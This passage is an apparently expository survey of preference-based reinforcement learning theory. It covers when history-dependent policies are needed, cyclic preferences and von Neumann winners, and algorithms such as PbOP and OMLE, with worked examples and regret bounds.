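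Chen and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, leave tasks with several turns as an open problem. The principle behind their method does carry over to the estimation of utilities, as a short calculation shows. With $n$ comparisons of two trajectories whose utilities differ by $x$, the variance of the estimated difference is about $(2+e^x+e^{-x})/n$. Measuring a difference of 10 directly gives a variance of about $22{,}000/n$. If trajectories with utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 are available in between, the learner can divide the same $n$ comparisons among five gaps of 2 and add up the results. The variance is then

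$$5\times\frac{2+e^{2}+e^{-2}}{n/5}\approx\frac{238}{n},$$

so the chain needs about 93 times fewer comparisons for the same precision. The Preference-to-Reward interface does the opposite, since it compares every trajectory with one that a random policy produced, and a good trajectory may be far above it. PR-LSVI compares successive policies, which should usually be closer in utility, but its proof still assumes the smallest slope throughout.

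## When the best policy depends on history

The algorithms in the last section that plan by Bellman backups assume an additive utility and try to maximize expected return. Under these two conditions, some Markov policy is optimal, whether or not the learner can see the rewards. The second reason Chen and colleagues gave in 2022, that the best policy may need memory, applies only when one of these conditions fails. This can happen because the person's utility isn't additive, because the learner aims for something other than expected return, such as a high win probability, or because the preferences are cyclic, so that no utility describes them.

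### A utility that is not additive

In the smallest example, the robot passes through state $L$ or state $R$ with probability one half each. Both lead to the same state $m$, where the robot takes action $a$ or action $b$. The judge gives the episode a utility of 1 for $a$ after $L$ or $b$ after $R$, and 0 otherwise.

A Markov policy takes $a$ at $m$ with some probability $p$, whatever came before. Its expected utility is

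$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

so every Markov policy scores 0.5. A policy that remembers the first state scores 1.

The policy with memory and a Markov policy that tosses a coin at $m$ both take each action on half of their visits to $m$, so any additive reward would give them the same expected total. The judge's utility differs between them because it depends on the combination of the action and the state visited before $m$, and visit counts don't show which actions followed which states.

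More comparisons would not help if the reward model is additive. The reward for $a$ at $m$ would have to be 1 higher than the reward for $b$ to explain the judge's choices after $L$, but 1 lower to explain the choices after $R$. If the data cover all four trajectories evenly, the best additive fit gives both actions the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks a matching trajectory over a mismatched one 73% of the time, so the additive fit wrongly represents a consistent judge as one who answers at random.

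Learning an arbitrary utility is impractical in all but tiny problems. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) point out in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* that every trajectory would have to appear in at least one comparison. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are $40^5$ trajectories, or about 102 million. They therefore assume additive rewards, and note that approximating a non-additive utility this way loses a little performance. In the matching example, however, the loss is half of the achievable utility. Pacchiano and colleagues keep the general utility but assume that it is a weighted sum of known features of the whole trajectory, so the learner only has to find the weights. For the matching example, a single feature that records whether the action matched would be enough.

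Some utilities are not additive, but the best policy for them still needs no memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 paper that derives the form of the utility from axioms about preferences, shows that an axiom called memorylessness allows each step to add a reward and also multiply all later rewards by a factor. Suppose that a rough track damages the robot's cargo and halves the value of anything it delivers afterwards. The two possible deliveries in the town are worth 2 and 1 if the robot came by road, and 1 and 0.5 if it came by track. The gap between them depends on the route, so the utility is not additive, but the better delivery is the same either way. In general, a positive factor scales the differences between later options without changing which option is best.

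So for a learner that maximises expected utility, a Markov policy is enough if the judge's ranking of the possible continuations from each state, including gambles between them, does not depend on how the robot got there. The matching judge does not meet this condition, because its ranking reverses depending on the robot's history. The regret-based preference model described earlier does not cause this problem, because a sum of advantages is still a sum over steps.

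### Additive rewards with win probability as the goal

Memory can also help when rewards are perfectly additive, because a high expected return doesn't guarantee a high win probability. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return, but a judge who always picks the higher return prefers it only 10% of the time.

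To see how this creates a need for memory, suppose the judge makes no mistakes and ties count as half a win. One opening action always gives a reward of 2.5, with no further reward after it. The other leads at random to one of two states, with rewards 0 and 2, and then to a state $m$. At $m$, the action "safe" adds 1, while "risky" adds 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 1.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Win probability against the certain 2.5 | Win probability against "risky after 0, safe after 2" |
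|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always safe | 1 (0.5), 3 (0.5) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Always risky | −1 (0.3), 1 (0.3), 3 (0.2), 5 (0.2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.465 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 2 | 1 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 2 | −1 (0.3), 3 (0.7) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The numbers in brackets are probabilities. For example, always playing safe gives a return of 1 or 3. A return of 1 beats the policy in the last row only when that policy ends on −1, and a return of 3 also ties with its 3, so the win probability is

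$$0.5\times0.3+0.5\times(0.3+\tfrac12\times0.7)=0.475.$$

The policy in the last row beats each of the other four. Randomising among the policies only averages their win probabilities, so no mixture beats it either, and it is the von Neumann winner. Its expected return is 1.8, below the 2.5 that the robot could have had for certain.

The policy needs memory because the reward already collected determines how much more the robot needs to win, just as a football team plays differently when it is behind. After collecting 0, playing safe leads to a total of 1, which is certain to lose to 2.5, while the risky action reaches 3 in 40% of cases. After collecting 2, playing safe is certain to reach 3. If the goal were expected return, the amount already collected would not matter.

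A noisy judge can remove the conflict between the two goals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy with memory beats the certain 2.5 with probability

$$0.7\,\sigma(0.5)+0.3\,\sigma(-3.5)\approx0.44,$$

because its frequent wins are narrow and a noisy judge often misses them. The certain option then beats all the others and is best by both measures. If every reward were twice as large, the judge would make fewer mistakes, the 0.44 would become 0.51, and the policy with memory would be the von Neumann winner again. Whether memory pays can therefore depend on the scale of the rewards, which has no effect on the policy with the highest expected return.

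Xu and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is one half plus a constant times their difference in return. Averaging over the trajectories of two policies then gives one half plus the same constant times the difference in expected return. The logistic function is nearly linear for small differences, which explains why the conflict is smaller with the original rewards than with the doubled ones.

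Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the conflict by defining the probability that one policy beats another as $\sigma$ of the difference in their expected utilities, so the policy with the highest expected utility also wins every comparison. This is not how often a person would prefer one policy's trajectory to the other's, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear and the definition averages utilities before applying it rather than averaging afterwards. With the doubled rewards, their definition gives the policy with memory a probability of $\sigma(-1.4)$, or about 0.20, against the certain option, while a person who watched the trajectories would prefer it 51% of the time.

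Win probability makes sense as a goal when there is no utility to maximise. When a utility exists, maximising win probability can favour a policy that gives up a good certain outcome for frequent narrow wins. In this example, that policy ends on −1 in 30% of episodes.

### Objectives that penalise risk

Past rewards also matter for goals other than win probability, such as conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) includes this among its objectives and studies preference-based learning for applications such as driving, where rare bad outcomes matter more than the average.

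In a slightly changed version of the example, the best action depends on what the robot has already earned. After earning 0 or 2, the robot can add 1 for certain, or gamble and add 3 or 0 with equal probability. The objective is the average return over the worst half of episodes. Always taking the certain 1 gives returns of 1 and 3, so the worst half averages 1. Always gambling gives 0, 3, 2 and 5 with equal probability, and the worst half, 0 and 2, also averages 1. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss gives 1 as well. But if the robot gambles after 0 and takes the certain 1 after 2, its returns are 0 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.75, so the worst half averages 1.5.

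Zhao and colleagues call such an objective static because it applies to the distribution of whole returns. They contrast it with nested objectives, which adjust for risk at every step and still allow a Bellman recursion. In the example, suppose the robot at $m$ considers only the worse half of what can happen next. Playing safe is then worth 1 and the alternative 0, so it plays safe whatever it has earned so far. With additive rewards, the optimal policy for a nested objective therefore needs no memory, though they concede that nested objectives are harder to interpret.

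### Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

When policies beat each other in a cycle, none of them is best in the ordinary sense. Xu and colleagues show that a cycle can arise between policies even if the judge ranks trajectories by an additive reward and never makes a mistake. Their example has three policies:

| Policy | Return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
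| $\pi_1$ | 0.02 for certain | 0.02 |
| $\pi_2$ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Policy $\pi_1$ beats $\pi_0$ with probability 0.8, $\pi_2$ beats $\pi_1$ with probability 0.6, and $\pi_0$ beats $\pi_2$ with probability 0.52, so the policies form a cycle. The trajectories themselves have a clear order, and the cycle comes entirely from chance in the environment. Xu and colleagues conclude that assumptions about how people compare trajectories are not enough to single out one best policy.

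Preferences between trajectories can also be cyclic. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which individual people had cyclic preferences. Groups may have them more often. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues point out that a population can have cyclic preferences even when each member's are consistent. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes cyclic preferences as frequent in practice when a dataset combines many people's judgements.

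Dudík and colleagues proposed the von Neumann winner as a goal for such cases. It is a randomised choice among policies that wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy. In the cycle above it is

$$\pi_0\ \text{with probability}\ \tfrac{5}{21},\qquad \pi_1\ \text{with probability}\ \tfrac{1}{21},\qquad \pi_2\ \text{with probability}\ \tfrac{15}{21}.$$

Against $\pi_0$, for instance, the mixture gains 0.3 over one half when it draws $\pi_1$ and loses 0.02 when it draws $\pi_2$. These contributions cancel because $\tfrac{1}{21}\times0.3=\tfrac{15}{21}\times0.02$, so the result is exactly one half. The same happens against $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The mixture's expected return is about 0.265, less than the 0.3 of $\pi_2$, so the two goals lead to different policies here too.

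The proof that such a mixture always exists treats the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom picks a policy at random from a finite list, with probabilities of their choosing. Let $v$ be the largest margin over one half that the first player can guarantee. Both players choose from the same list, so the second can also guarantee $v$, and the lowest margin to which the second can hold the first is therefore $-v$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this lowest margin is also $v$. So $v=-v$, which means that $v=0$, and the mixture that guarantees this margin wins at least half the time against any policy or mixture from the list.

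Under other definitions of a winner, duplicating a policy can change which one wins. The Borda winner is the option with the highest chance of beating a random one from the list. Counting a policy's tie with itself, the chances in the example are 0.41, 0.57 and 0.53, so $\pi_1$ wins although its expected return is by far the lowest. Adding two more copies of $\pi_1$ to the list makes $\pi_2$ the winner. Dudík and colleagues stress that a list of policies may contain many duplicates, such as policies that differ only in situations that never occur. Duplicates don't affect the von Neumann winner, which divides a policy's weight among its copies. If a single policy beats all the others, as in the example with the certain 2.5, it is the only von Neumann winner.

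The concept is still used. For example, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a regularised version of it as the goal of learning.

### Why mixtures of policies need memory

The policies in the cycle differ only in their first action, so a Markov policy can play the winning mixture by choosing that action at random. Cyclic preferences require memory only when the policies in the mixture differ at more than one step, because the robot then has to remember which policy it is following.

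Suppose the robot takes action $x$ or $y$ at the start, reaches the same state $m$ either way, and then takes $x$ or $y$ again. The judge scores each trajectory on three criteria and prefers whichever scores better on two of them, as in the example from Colaço Carr and colleagues.

| Trajectory | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ then $x$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $y$ then $y$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
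| $x$ then $y$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $y$ then $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here $xx$ beats $yy$, $yy$ beats $xy$, and $xy$ beats $xx$, while $yx$ loses to all three. Three people with consistent rankings, one per column, would produce the same cycle by majority vote. The only von Neumann winner plays $xx$, $yy$, and $xy$ with probability one third each.

No Markov policy can do this. A Markov policy that sometimes plays $xx$ and sometimes plays $yy$ must use both actions at both steps, and since its second action doesn't depend on its first, it will sometimes play $yx$ too. The Markov policy that matches the winner's action frequencies at each step plays $x$ with probability 2/3 at the start and 1/3 at $m$. It plays $yx$ with probability 1/9 and loses to $yy$ with probability 2/3. Every Markov policy in this example loses to some other Markov policy, so a learner that searches only Markov policies can't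 find a winner.

A history-dependent policy can play the mixture. It starts with $x$ with probability $2/3$, tosses a coin at $m$ if it started with $x$, and plays $y$ if it started with $y$. More generally, for any mixture of policies, there is a single history-dependent policy that, given any history, takes each action with the same probability as the mixture. This policy produces every trajectory with the same probability as the mixture, so it has the same win probabilities. The Markov replacement of Laroche and colleagues, described earlier, does not guarantee this.

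With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies, so the minimax argument gives a winning mixture and the construction turns it into a single policy. Chen and colleagues assume that an unbeaten policy exists, but Wang and colleagues observe that one always does, for this reason. Chen and colleagues therefore need history-dependent policies to make their goal well defined, as well as to reach a higher score. Xu and colleagues, however, set the von Neumann winner aside because finding it usually means handling exponentially many policies.

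### Hidden rewards do not by themselves require memory

Zhao and colleagues also give an argument for memory that does not depend on the utility or the goal. They write that the learner gets feedback only on whole episodes, so it cannot see the reward or compute a target value at each step. They conclude that it cannot decide from the current state alone and should use a history-dependent policy.

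This confuses what the learner can observe with what the best policy depends on. If rewards are additive and the goal is expected return, the best action in a state depends on the rewards and transitions that follow it, and hiding the rewards from the learner doesn't change them. The delivery robot should take the track and make the best delivery wherever it ends up, even if nobody ever tells it a reward. Remembering the episode wouldn't reveal the rewards either, because its history contains only states and actions. The learner gets its information about rewards from comparisons of earlier episodes, and it can store that information in a fitted reward. PR-LSVI, described earlier, learns a Markov policy this way from comparisons of whole trajectories.

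One of the paper's own results supports this. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when the utility is a sum of step rewards, their history-based recursion and the usual state-based one give a policy the same value under a nested objective. They also allow static risk objectives and non-additive utilities, so their other reasons for using history-dependent policies are sound.

Xu and colleagues had already shown how to find a Markov policy without estimating any step rewards. They did so although they made the same point about hidden rewards and shifts that Chen and colleagues later repeated. Their first algorithm assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and works backwards:

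1. At each state of the last step, try pairs of actions, ask the person to compare the results, and keep the action that wins.
2. Move one step back. At each state there, compare actions in the same way, following each one with the choices already made for later steps.
3. Continue to the first step.

Both trajectories in a comparison start from the same state, so an unknown constant in the utility cancels. The algorithm outputs one action for each state and step. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected return, it needs on the order of $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the total number of states across all steps and $A$ is the number of actions.

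Without a simulator, the robot has to reach each state before it can compare actions there. The second algorithm therefore assigns an artificial reward of 1 for arriving at the chosen state and uses an ordinary value-based method to learn how to get there. This method works here because the learner knows the reward exactly. In simulations on a 4-by-4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, the algorithm mostly did better than two earlier methods, one of which estimates action values from comparisons.

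The guarantees require that, from any state, a policy with a higher expected return wins comparisons by a margin at least proportional to its lead in expected return. This assumption rules out the conflicts described above. The example with the certain 2.5 violates it, because that option has an expected return 0.5 higher than always playing safe but only ties with it in comparisons. On this example, the algorithm would first compare the two actions at $m$, where safe beats risky with probability 0.6. It would then discard risky for good, so it could never find the policy that plays risky after 0.

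### When a Markov policy is enough

In the table, a Markov policy may use the step number, and "enough" means that some Markov policy does as well as any history-dependent one.

| What the judge compares | Goal | Is a Markov policy always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive utility | Expected utility | Yes |
| Additive utility | Win probability with a linear link | Yes |
| Additive utility | Win probability with another link, or a static risk objective | No |
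| Utility that is not additive | Expected utility | Only if the ranking of continuations never depends on the past, or in special environments |
| Any utility, with deterministic transitions and one starting state | Expected utility or win probability | Yes |
| Final states only, even with cyclic preferences | Win probability | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with cyclic preferences | Win probability | No |

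In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory. The trajectory with the highest utility wins at least half of its comparisons with any other, since the link is increasing and equals one half at zero. As Wang and colleagues note, the von Neumann winner is then the policy with the highest utility. It needs no memory, even if the utility is not additive, because a fixed list of one action per step reproduces the trajectory. This argument requires the single starting state. In the matching example, everything after the first coin toss is deterministic, but the best second action depends on the outcome of the toss.

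In some tasks, preferences depend only on the final state. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that a person might judge the cleaning of a kitchen only by how it looks at the end. For any history-dependent policy, there is then a Markov policy that reaches each final state with the same probability. The two policies have the same win probability against every opponent, so if the first is a von Neumann winner, the second is too. Wang and colleagues can therefore look for a von Neumann winner with algorithms that compete only against Markov policies, even when preferences between final states are cyclic.

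## Why Bellman backups fail on history, and searching over whole policies

If the judge's utility depends on how the robot reached its current state, a Bellman backup has no correct value to use for that state. In the matching example, the robot reaches $m$ through $L$ or $R$, and the judge wants action $a$ after $L$ and action $b$ after $R$. We can extend the example with an earlier choice between two opening actions. The first leads to $L$ or $R$ with equal probability, and the second leads to $L$ with probability 0.9.

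A value-based learner estimates the value of $a$ at $m$ by averaging the utility of the episodes in which the robot took $a$ there. If the robot's choice at $m$ ignores the past, this average equals the share of episodes that came through $L$.

| How the robot reached $m$ | Value of $a$ at $m$ | Value of $b$ at $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| First opening action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second opening action | 0.9 | 0.1 |
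| Known to have come through $L$ | 1 | 0 |
| Known to have come through $R$ | 0 | 1 |

With an additive reward, all four rows would be the same. Here, the value of $m$ depends on the opening action, but the backup works from the last step to the first, so it needs that value before choosing the opening action.

Suppose the learner gathers its data with the first opening action. Both actions at $m$ then look worth 0.5, and so does $m$, so the backup gives 0.5 to both opening actions. These estimates don't favour the second opening action, although following it with $a$ would score 0.9, and more data gathered the same way won't change them. If the learner happens to break the tie in favour of the second opening action, its next estimates at $m$ are 0.9 and 0.1, and it settles on a policy that scores 0.9, whereas a robot that remembered its route would score 1.

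### Treating the history as the state

Backups become valid again if the learner gives a value to each history instead of each state. Write $x_h=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_h)$ for everything up to the choice at step $h$. Then

$$V_H(x_H)=\max_a u(x_H,a),\qquad V_h(x_h)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_h,a)\,V_{h+1}(x_h,a,s').$$

In the example, the histories through $L$ and $R$ are each worth 1, so both opening actions are worth 1. The recursion works for any utility because the whole utility arrives at the last step, when the history contains everything the judge will see. It also finds the policy with the highest win probability against a fixed opponent, where a trajectory's utility is its average chance of beating the opponent's trajectory.

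The trouble is the size of the table. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the number of histories at the last step is

$$10^{10}\times4^{9}\approx2.6\times10^{15},$$

compared with 100 pairs of a state and a step. At eight bytes each, the values would fill about 21 petabytes. A robot that ran a million episodes per second would need more than 80 years to visit every history once, and a single visit says little about an average.

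The learner can calculate these values from two small models instead of estimating each value from data. The first model describes the environment. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, so this model needs only 400 probabilities, ten for each of the 40 state-action pairs. The second model describes the judge's preferences, which may depend on only a few features of a trajectory. The amount of data the learner needs then depends on the size of the models, but computing with 2.6 quadrillion histories is still a problem.

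### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, takes this approach and never assigns a value to a state. The learner starts with a class of candidate transition models and a class of candidate preference functions, and assumes that each class contains the true one. Each round has six steps.

1. Fit the preference function by least squares. The learner picks the candidate $f$ with the smallest sum of $(f(\tau_1,\tau_2)-o)^2$ over past comparisons, where $o$ is the person's answer, 1 or 0.
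2. Keep every candidate whose predictions for the past pairs are close enough to those of the fitted one. The preference bonus of a new pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement about it among the candidates kept.
3. Fit the transition probabilities in the same way and keep the models close to the fit. The transition bonus of a trajectory adds up, over its steps, the largest disagreement about what happens next.
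4. Form the set of policies that no other policy clearly beats. A policy stays if, against every opponent, its estimated win probability plus the expected bonuses is at least one half.
5. From this set, choose the two policies with the largest expected bonuses when compared with each other.
6. Run each for one episode and ask the person which trajectory is better.

Least squares suits answers of 1 and 0 because the prediction that minimizes squared error over a list of such answers is their average. If the person prefers one trajectory to another in 73 of 100 trials, the best prediction for that pair is 0.73.

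Step 3 uses the regression target described earlier, the function of the next state on which the remaining models disagree most. This target was introduced for a learner with no value estimates, but it also handles history. After any given history, the chance of winning is a function of the next state with values between 0 and 1, and this function is different for each history. The largest disagreement over all such functions is at least as large as the disagreement on any one of them, so the learner needs only one bonus per state and action, rather than a separate one for each history.

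As an example of steps 4 and 5, suppose that three policies remain and that the environment is known and deterministic. Each policy then produces a single trajectory, and the transition bonuses are zero.

| Comparison | Estimated chance that the first wins | Preference bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ against $B$ | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| $A$ against $C$ | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $B$ against $C$ | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Policy $C$ has an estimated 0.20 chance of beating $A$. The bonus raises this to only 0.30, so the learner eliminates $C$. Policy $B$ reaches $0.40+0.15=0.55$ against $A$ and remains a candidate. The learner therefore runs $A$ and $B$. The comparison between $B$ and $C$ is more uncertain, but running it would use an episode on $C$, which is already known to be worse than $A$.

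### Why the regret stays low

The proof rests on a short chain of inequalities. Let $\pi^*$ be the von Neumann winner, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the chosen policies, and write $B(\pi,\pi')$ for the expected bonuses when $\pi$ meets $\pi'$. As long as the true models are among the candidates kept, $\pi^*$ survives step 4, because its true win probability is at least one half against everyone and the bonuses cover the error in the estimates. Then

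$$\Pr(\pi^*\succ\pi_1)-\tfrac12\ \le\ 2B(\pi^*,\pi_1)\ \le\ 2B(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_1$ also survived step 4, so its estimated win probability against $\pi^*$ is at most one bonus below one half, and the estimate is off by at most one more bonus. The second holds because the learner could have chosen $(\pi^*,\pi_1)$ but chose $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for its larger bonus. The same argument works for $\pi_2$, so the regret of the round is at most four times the bonus of $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$.

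A costly round is therefore an informative one. The eluder dimension, introduced earlier as a count of how often a learner can be badly wrong, limits how many such rounds there can be. Over $K$ rounds, Chen and colleagues bound the regret by

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\text{trans}}\,H K\log N_{\text{trans}}}+\sqrt{d_{\text{pref}}\,K\log N_{\text{pref}}}\Big).$$

Here $d_{\text{trans}}$ and $d_{\text{pref}}$ are the eluder dimensions of the two classes. Each covering number, $N_{\text{trans}}$ or $N_{\text{pref}}$, is the number of candidates needed for every member of its class to be close to at least one of them.

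If both models are linear in known features, and $d_{\text{trans}}$ and $d_{\text{pref}}$ now stand for the numbers of features, the upper bound and the matching lower bound are

$$\tilde O\big(d_{\text{trans}}\sqrt{HK}+d_{\text{pref}}\sqrt{K}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Omega\big(d_{\text{trans}}\sqrt{K}+d_{\text{pref}}\sqrt{K}\big).$$

The lower bound means that every algorithm has regret at least that large, up to a constant, on some problem of this kind. The upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors and by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term, which is about 3.2 for ten steps. Chen and his co-authors suspect that the upper bound is the loose one and that a finer analysis of the variance would tighten it.

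Regret can't exceed 1 per round, since each of the two policies contributes at most one half, so total regret over $K$ rounds is at most $K$. With ten preference features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the preference term in the upper bound is $10\sqrt K$. This is no better than the trivial bound of $K$ for the first 100 rounds, and after a million rounds it allows an average regret of 0.01. The transition term is much larger. A table for 10 states and 4 actions counts as 400 features, which gives about $1{,}265\sqrt K$ for ten steps. This drops below $K$ only after 1.6 million rounds.

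The number of histories doesn't appear explicitly in the regret bound, but it still affects the bound through $d_{\text{pref}}$ if the judge's preferences can be arbitrary. Ten steps allow about $10^{16}$ trajectories and $5\times10^{31}$ pairs, and a preference function with a separate entry for each pair has a dimension of about that size. The guarantee is useful only if somebody can specify a small class that contains the judge's true preferences.

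A flat link also raises the bound on the eluder dimension of the class. For preferences that follow a link function applied to $d$ features, this bound grows with the square of the ratio between the link's largest and smallest slopes. The preference term of the regret bound grows in proportion to the ratio, which is about 5,500 for the logistic function if utilities can differ by 10.

In an extension, PbOP+, the learner runs $n$ policies in each round and receives an answer for every pair of trajectories, so four episodes give six comparisons. For the same number of episodes, this shrinks the preference term in the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The transition term stays the same because the extra answers carry information only about the judge. The analysis treats them as separate pairwise answers, and Chen and colleagues leave open the case of a single ranking of all $n$ trajectories.

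### How large is the class of history-dependent policies?

Pacchiano and colleagues had earlier used the same plan of keeping every policy that might be best and running the most informative pair. Their utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known trajectory features, written $w^*\cdot\phi(\tau)$. The best policy for this utility may need memory, and they point out that the number of history-dependent policies grows faster than exponentially. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the number of deterministic history-dependent policies has more than $10^{15}$ digits.

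A learner that had to rule out each of these policies separately would never finish. Pacchiano and colleagues claim in their introduction that it needs to consider far fewer, because the logarithm of the covering number is only polynomial for policies that are best under some utility of the assumed form. The claim is plausible when the transitions are known, because two nearly equal weight vectors give every trajectory nearly the same utility, so the best policy for one is nearly best for the other. Taking the best policy for each weight vector on a fine grid therefore gives a list that includes a nearly best policy for every possible judge.

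The length of this list depends on the number of features, $d$. For vectors of length up to $W$ and a grid with spacing $\epsilon$, the list needs at most $((1+2W)/\epsilon)^d$ grid points. With ten features, $W=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the logarithm of this bound is about 57, while the logarithm of the number of deterministic history-dependent policies is about $3.6\times10^{15}$.

The proofs take a different route and don't build such a list. When the transitions are known, a policy affects expected utility only through its average features $\phi(\pi)$, which are $d$ numbers. The error in comparing two policies with estimated weights $w$ is then at most

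$$\big|(\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2))\cdot(w-w^*)\big|\ \le\ \|\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\|_{V^{-1}}\,\|w-w^*\|_{V},$$

where the matrix $V$ records which differences in features the learner has already explored. The second factor is the same for every pair of policies. So one bound on the error in the weights covers the entire class, however many policies it contains. In the matching example the only feature is whether the action matched, and each policy reduces to a single number between 0 and 1, its chance of matching. All the learner needs to find out is whether the judge likes a match or dislikes it.

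When the transitions are known, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T$, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the utilities and the flatness of the link. It does not depend on the number of states or actions.

Unknown transitions are harder, because the learner now computes each policy's average features from estimated probabilities. The error has to be small for every policy it might consider. The paper borrows a lemma from Chatterji and co-workers, who studied learning from one score per episode. For a fixed policy and any function of the trajectory with values between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, replacing the true transitions by the estimated ones changes the average by at most a sum over steps of

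$$4\eta\sqrt{\frac{U}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried action $a$ in state $s$. The main part of $U$ is $H\log(SA)$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. This is the logarithm of the number of trajectories, and for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps it is 37. A second version of the lemma covers all policies simultaneously and adds a term proportional to $S$ to $U$.

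It can do so because estimation errors depend only on the state and action. A policy with memory may choose actions based on any of $10^{15}$ histories, but each step still uses one of the same 40 sets of transition probabilities.

One step in the published proof seems too weak for policies with memory. Two of the lemmas for unknown transitions divide the allowed failure probability by $A^S$ to account for the number of policies. But $A^S$ counts only deterministic policies that choose actions from the current state alone, about a million in the example, and leaves out policies with memory. The version of the borrowed lemma that holds for all policies could probably fill the gap with a similar bound, since it includes a term of the same kind.

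With unknown transitions the stated regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\kappa d\sqrt T+H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH}+HS\sqrt{AdTH}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10 features, the second and third terms are each about $2{,}000\sqrt T$ and the first is $10\kappa\sqrt T$. Learning the environment is then the larger part of the bound unless $\kappa$ is in the hundreds, which the logistic link reaches when utilities can differ by about 6.

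### Learning from one score per episode

The borrowed lemma comes from the setting where the learner receives one score for each episode instead of comparisons. Chen and colleagues report that Efroni and co-workers (2020) first studied this setting assuming that the score is a sum of hidden step rewards, and that Chatterji and co-workers (2021) then dropped that assumption and let the score depend on the trajectory in other ways.

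Without the assumption, the second group had the same problem as a learner with comparisons, because a value for $m$ alone is ill-defined even when the learner sees the scores.

The estimation problem is similar too. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that their model looks like that of Chatterji and co-workers, with the difference $\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2)$ in place of the features of one trajectory. Exploration differs because a learner with scores can investigate one promising policy at a time, while a learner with comparisons has to choose a pair and learns nothing about a feature on which the two trajectories agree.

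The link between the settings also gives the lower bound for PbOP. Under the earlier conversion of success-or-failure scores into comparisons, regret in comparisons is exactly half the shortfall in successes. Anyone with scores could therefore convert them and run an algorithm for comparisons. If that algorithm had very low regret, its shortfall in successes would be smaller than Chen and colleagues prove any algorithm can achieve.

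With small changes, PbOP also works for scores, and its regret bound has the same form. The Preference-to-Reward interface described earlier can turn comparisons of whole trajectories into scores. This removes the unknown shift, but the algorithm that learns from the scores still has to handle the history problem.

### Likelihood methods and a game between two copies

OMLE, the optimistic likelihood method that Wang and colleagues adapt, replaces least squares with a test of how probable each model makes the data. It keeps a model if its log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest. Suppose a person prefers one trajectory to another in 60 of 100 trials. The log-likelihood is −67.3 for a model that gives this preference a probability of 0.6, −69.6 for one that gives it 0.7, and −98.4 for one that gives it 0.9. With a margin of 5, OMLE keeps the first two models and rejects the third.

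When the judge has a utility, additive or not, the learner chooses its policy by maximising

$$V^{\pi}_{r,P}-r(\tau_0)$$

over policies $\pi$ and the remaining utilities $r$ and transition models $P$. Subtracting the utility of the reference trajectory $\tau_0$ stops a candidate utility from winning just because it contains a large constant.

If preferences can be cyclic, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner through a game in which two players each control their own copy of the environment. At the end, the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory to the second player's. Each player may use only the history of its own copy, because the policy will later have to run alone. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy, and both players' policies are von Neumann winners.

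Neither player can see the other's position, so this is a game with hidden information, and an existing version of OMLE for such games applies with minor changes. The number of episodes it needs is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d_P\,|\Pi_{\text{exp}}|\ln|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{d_{\mathcal M}\ln|\mathcal M|}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The first term is for the transition models $\mathcal P$ and the second for the preference functions $\mathcal M$. Each contains a dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of exploration policies per round, $|\Pi_{\text{exp}}|$, is one in many settings. An accuracy of $\epsilon=0.02$ means that no policy beats the learner's with probability above 0.51.

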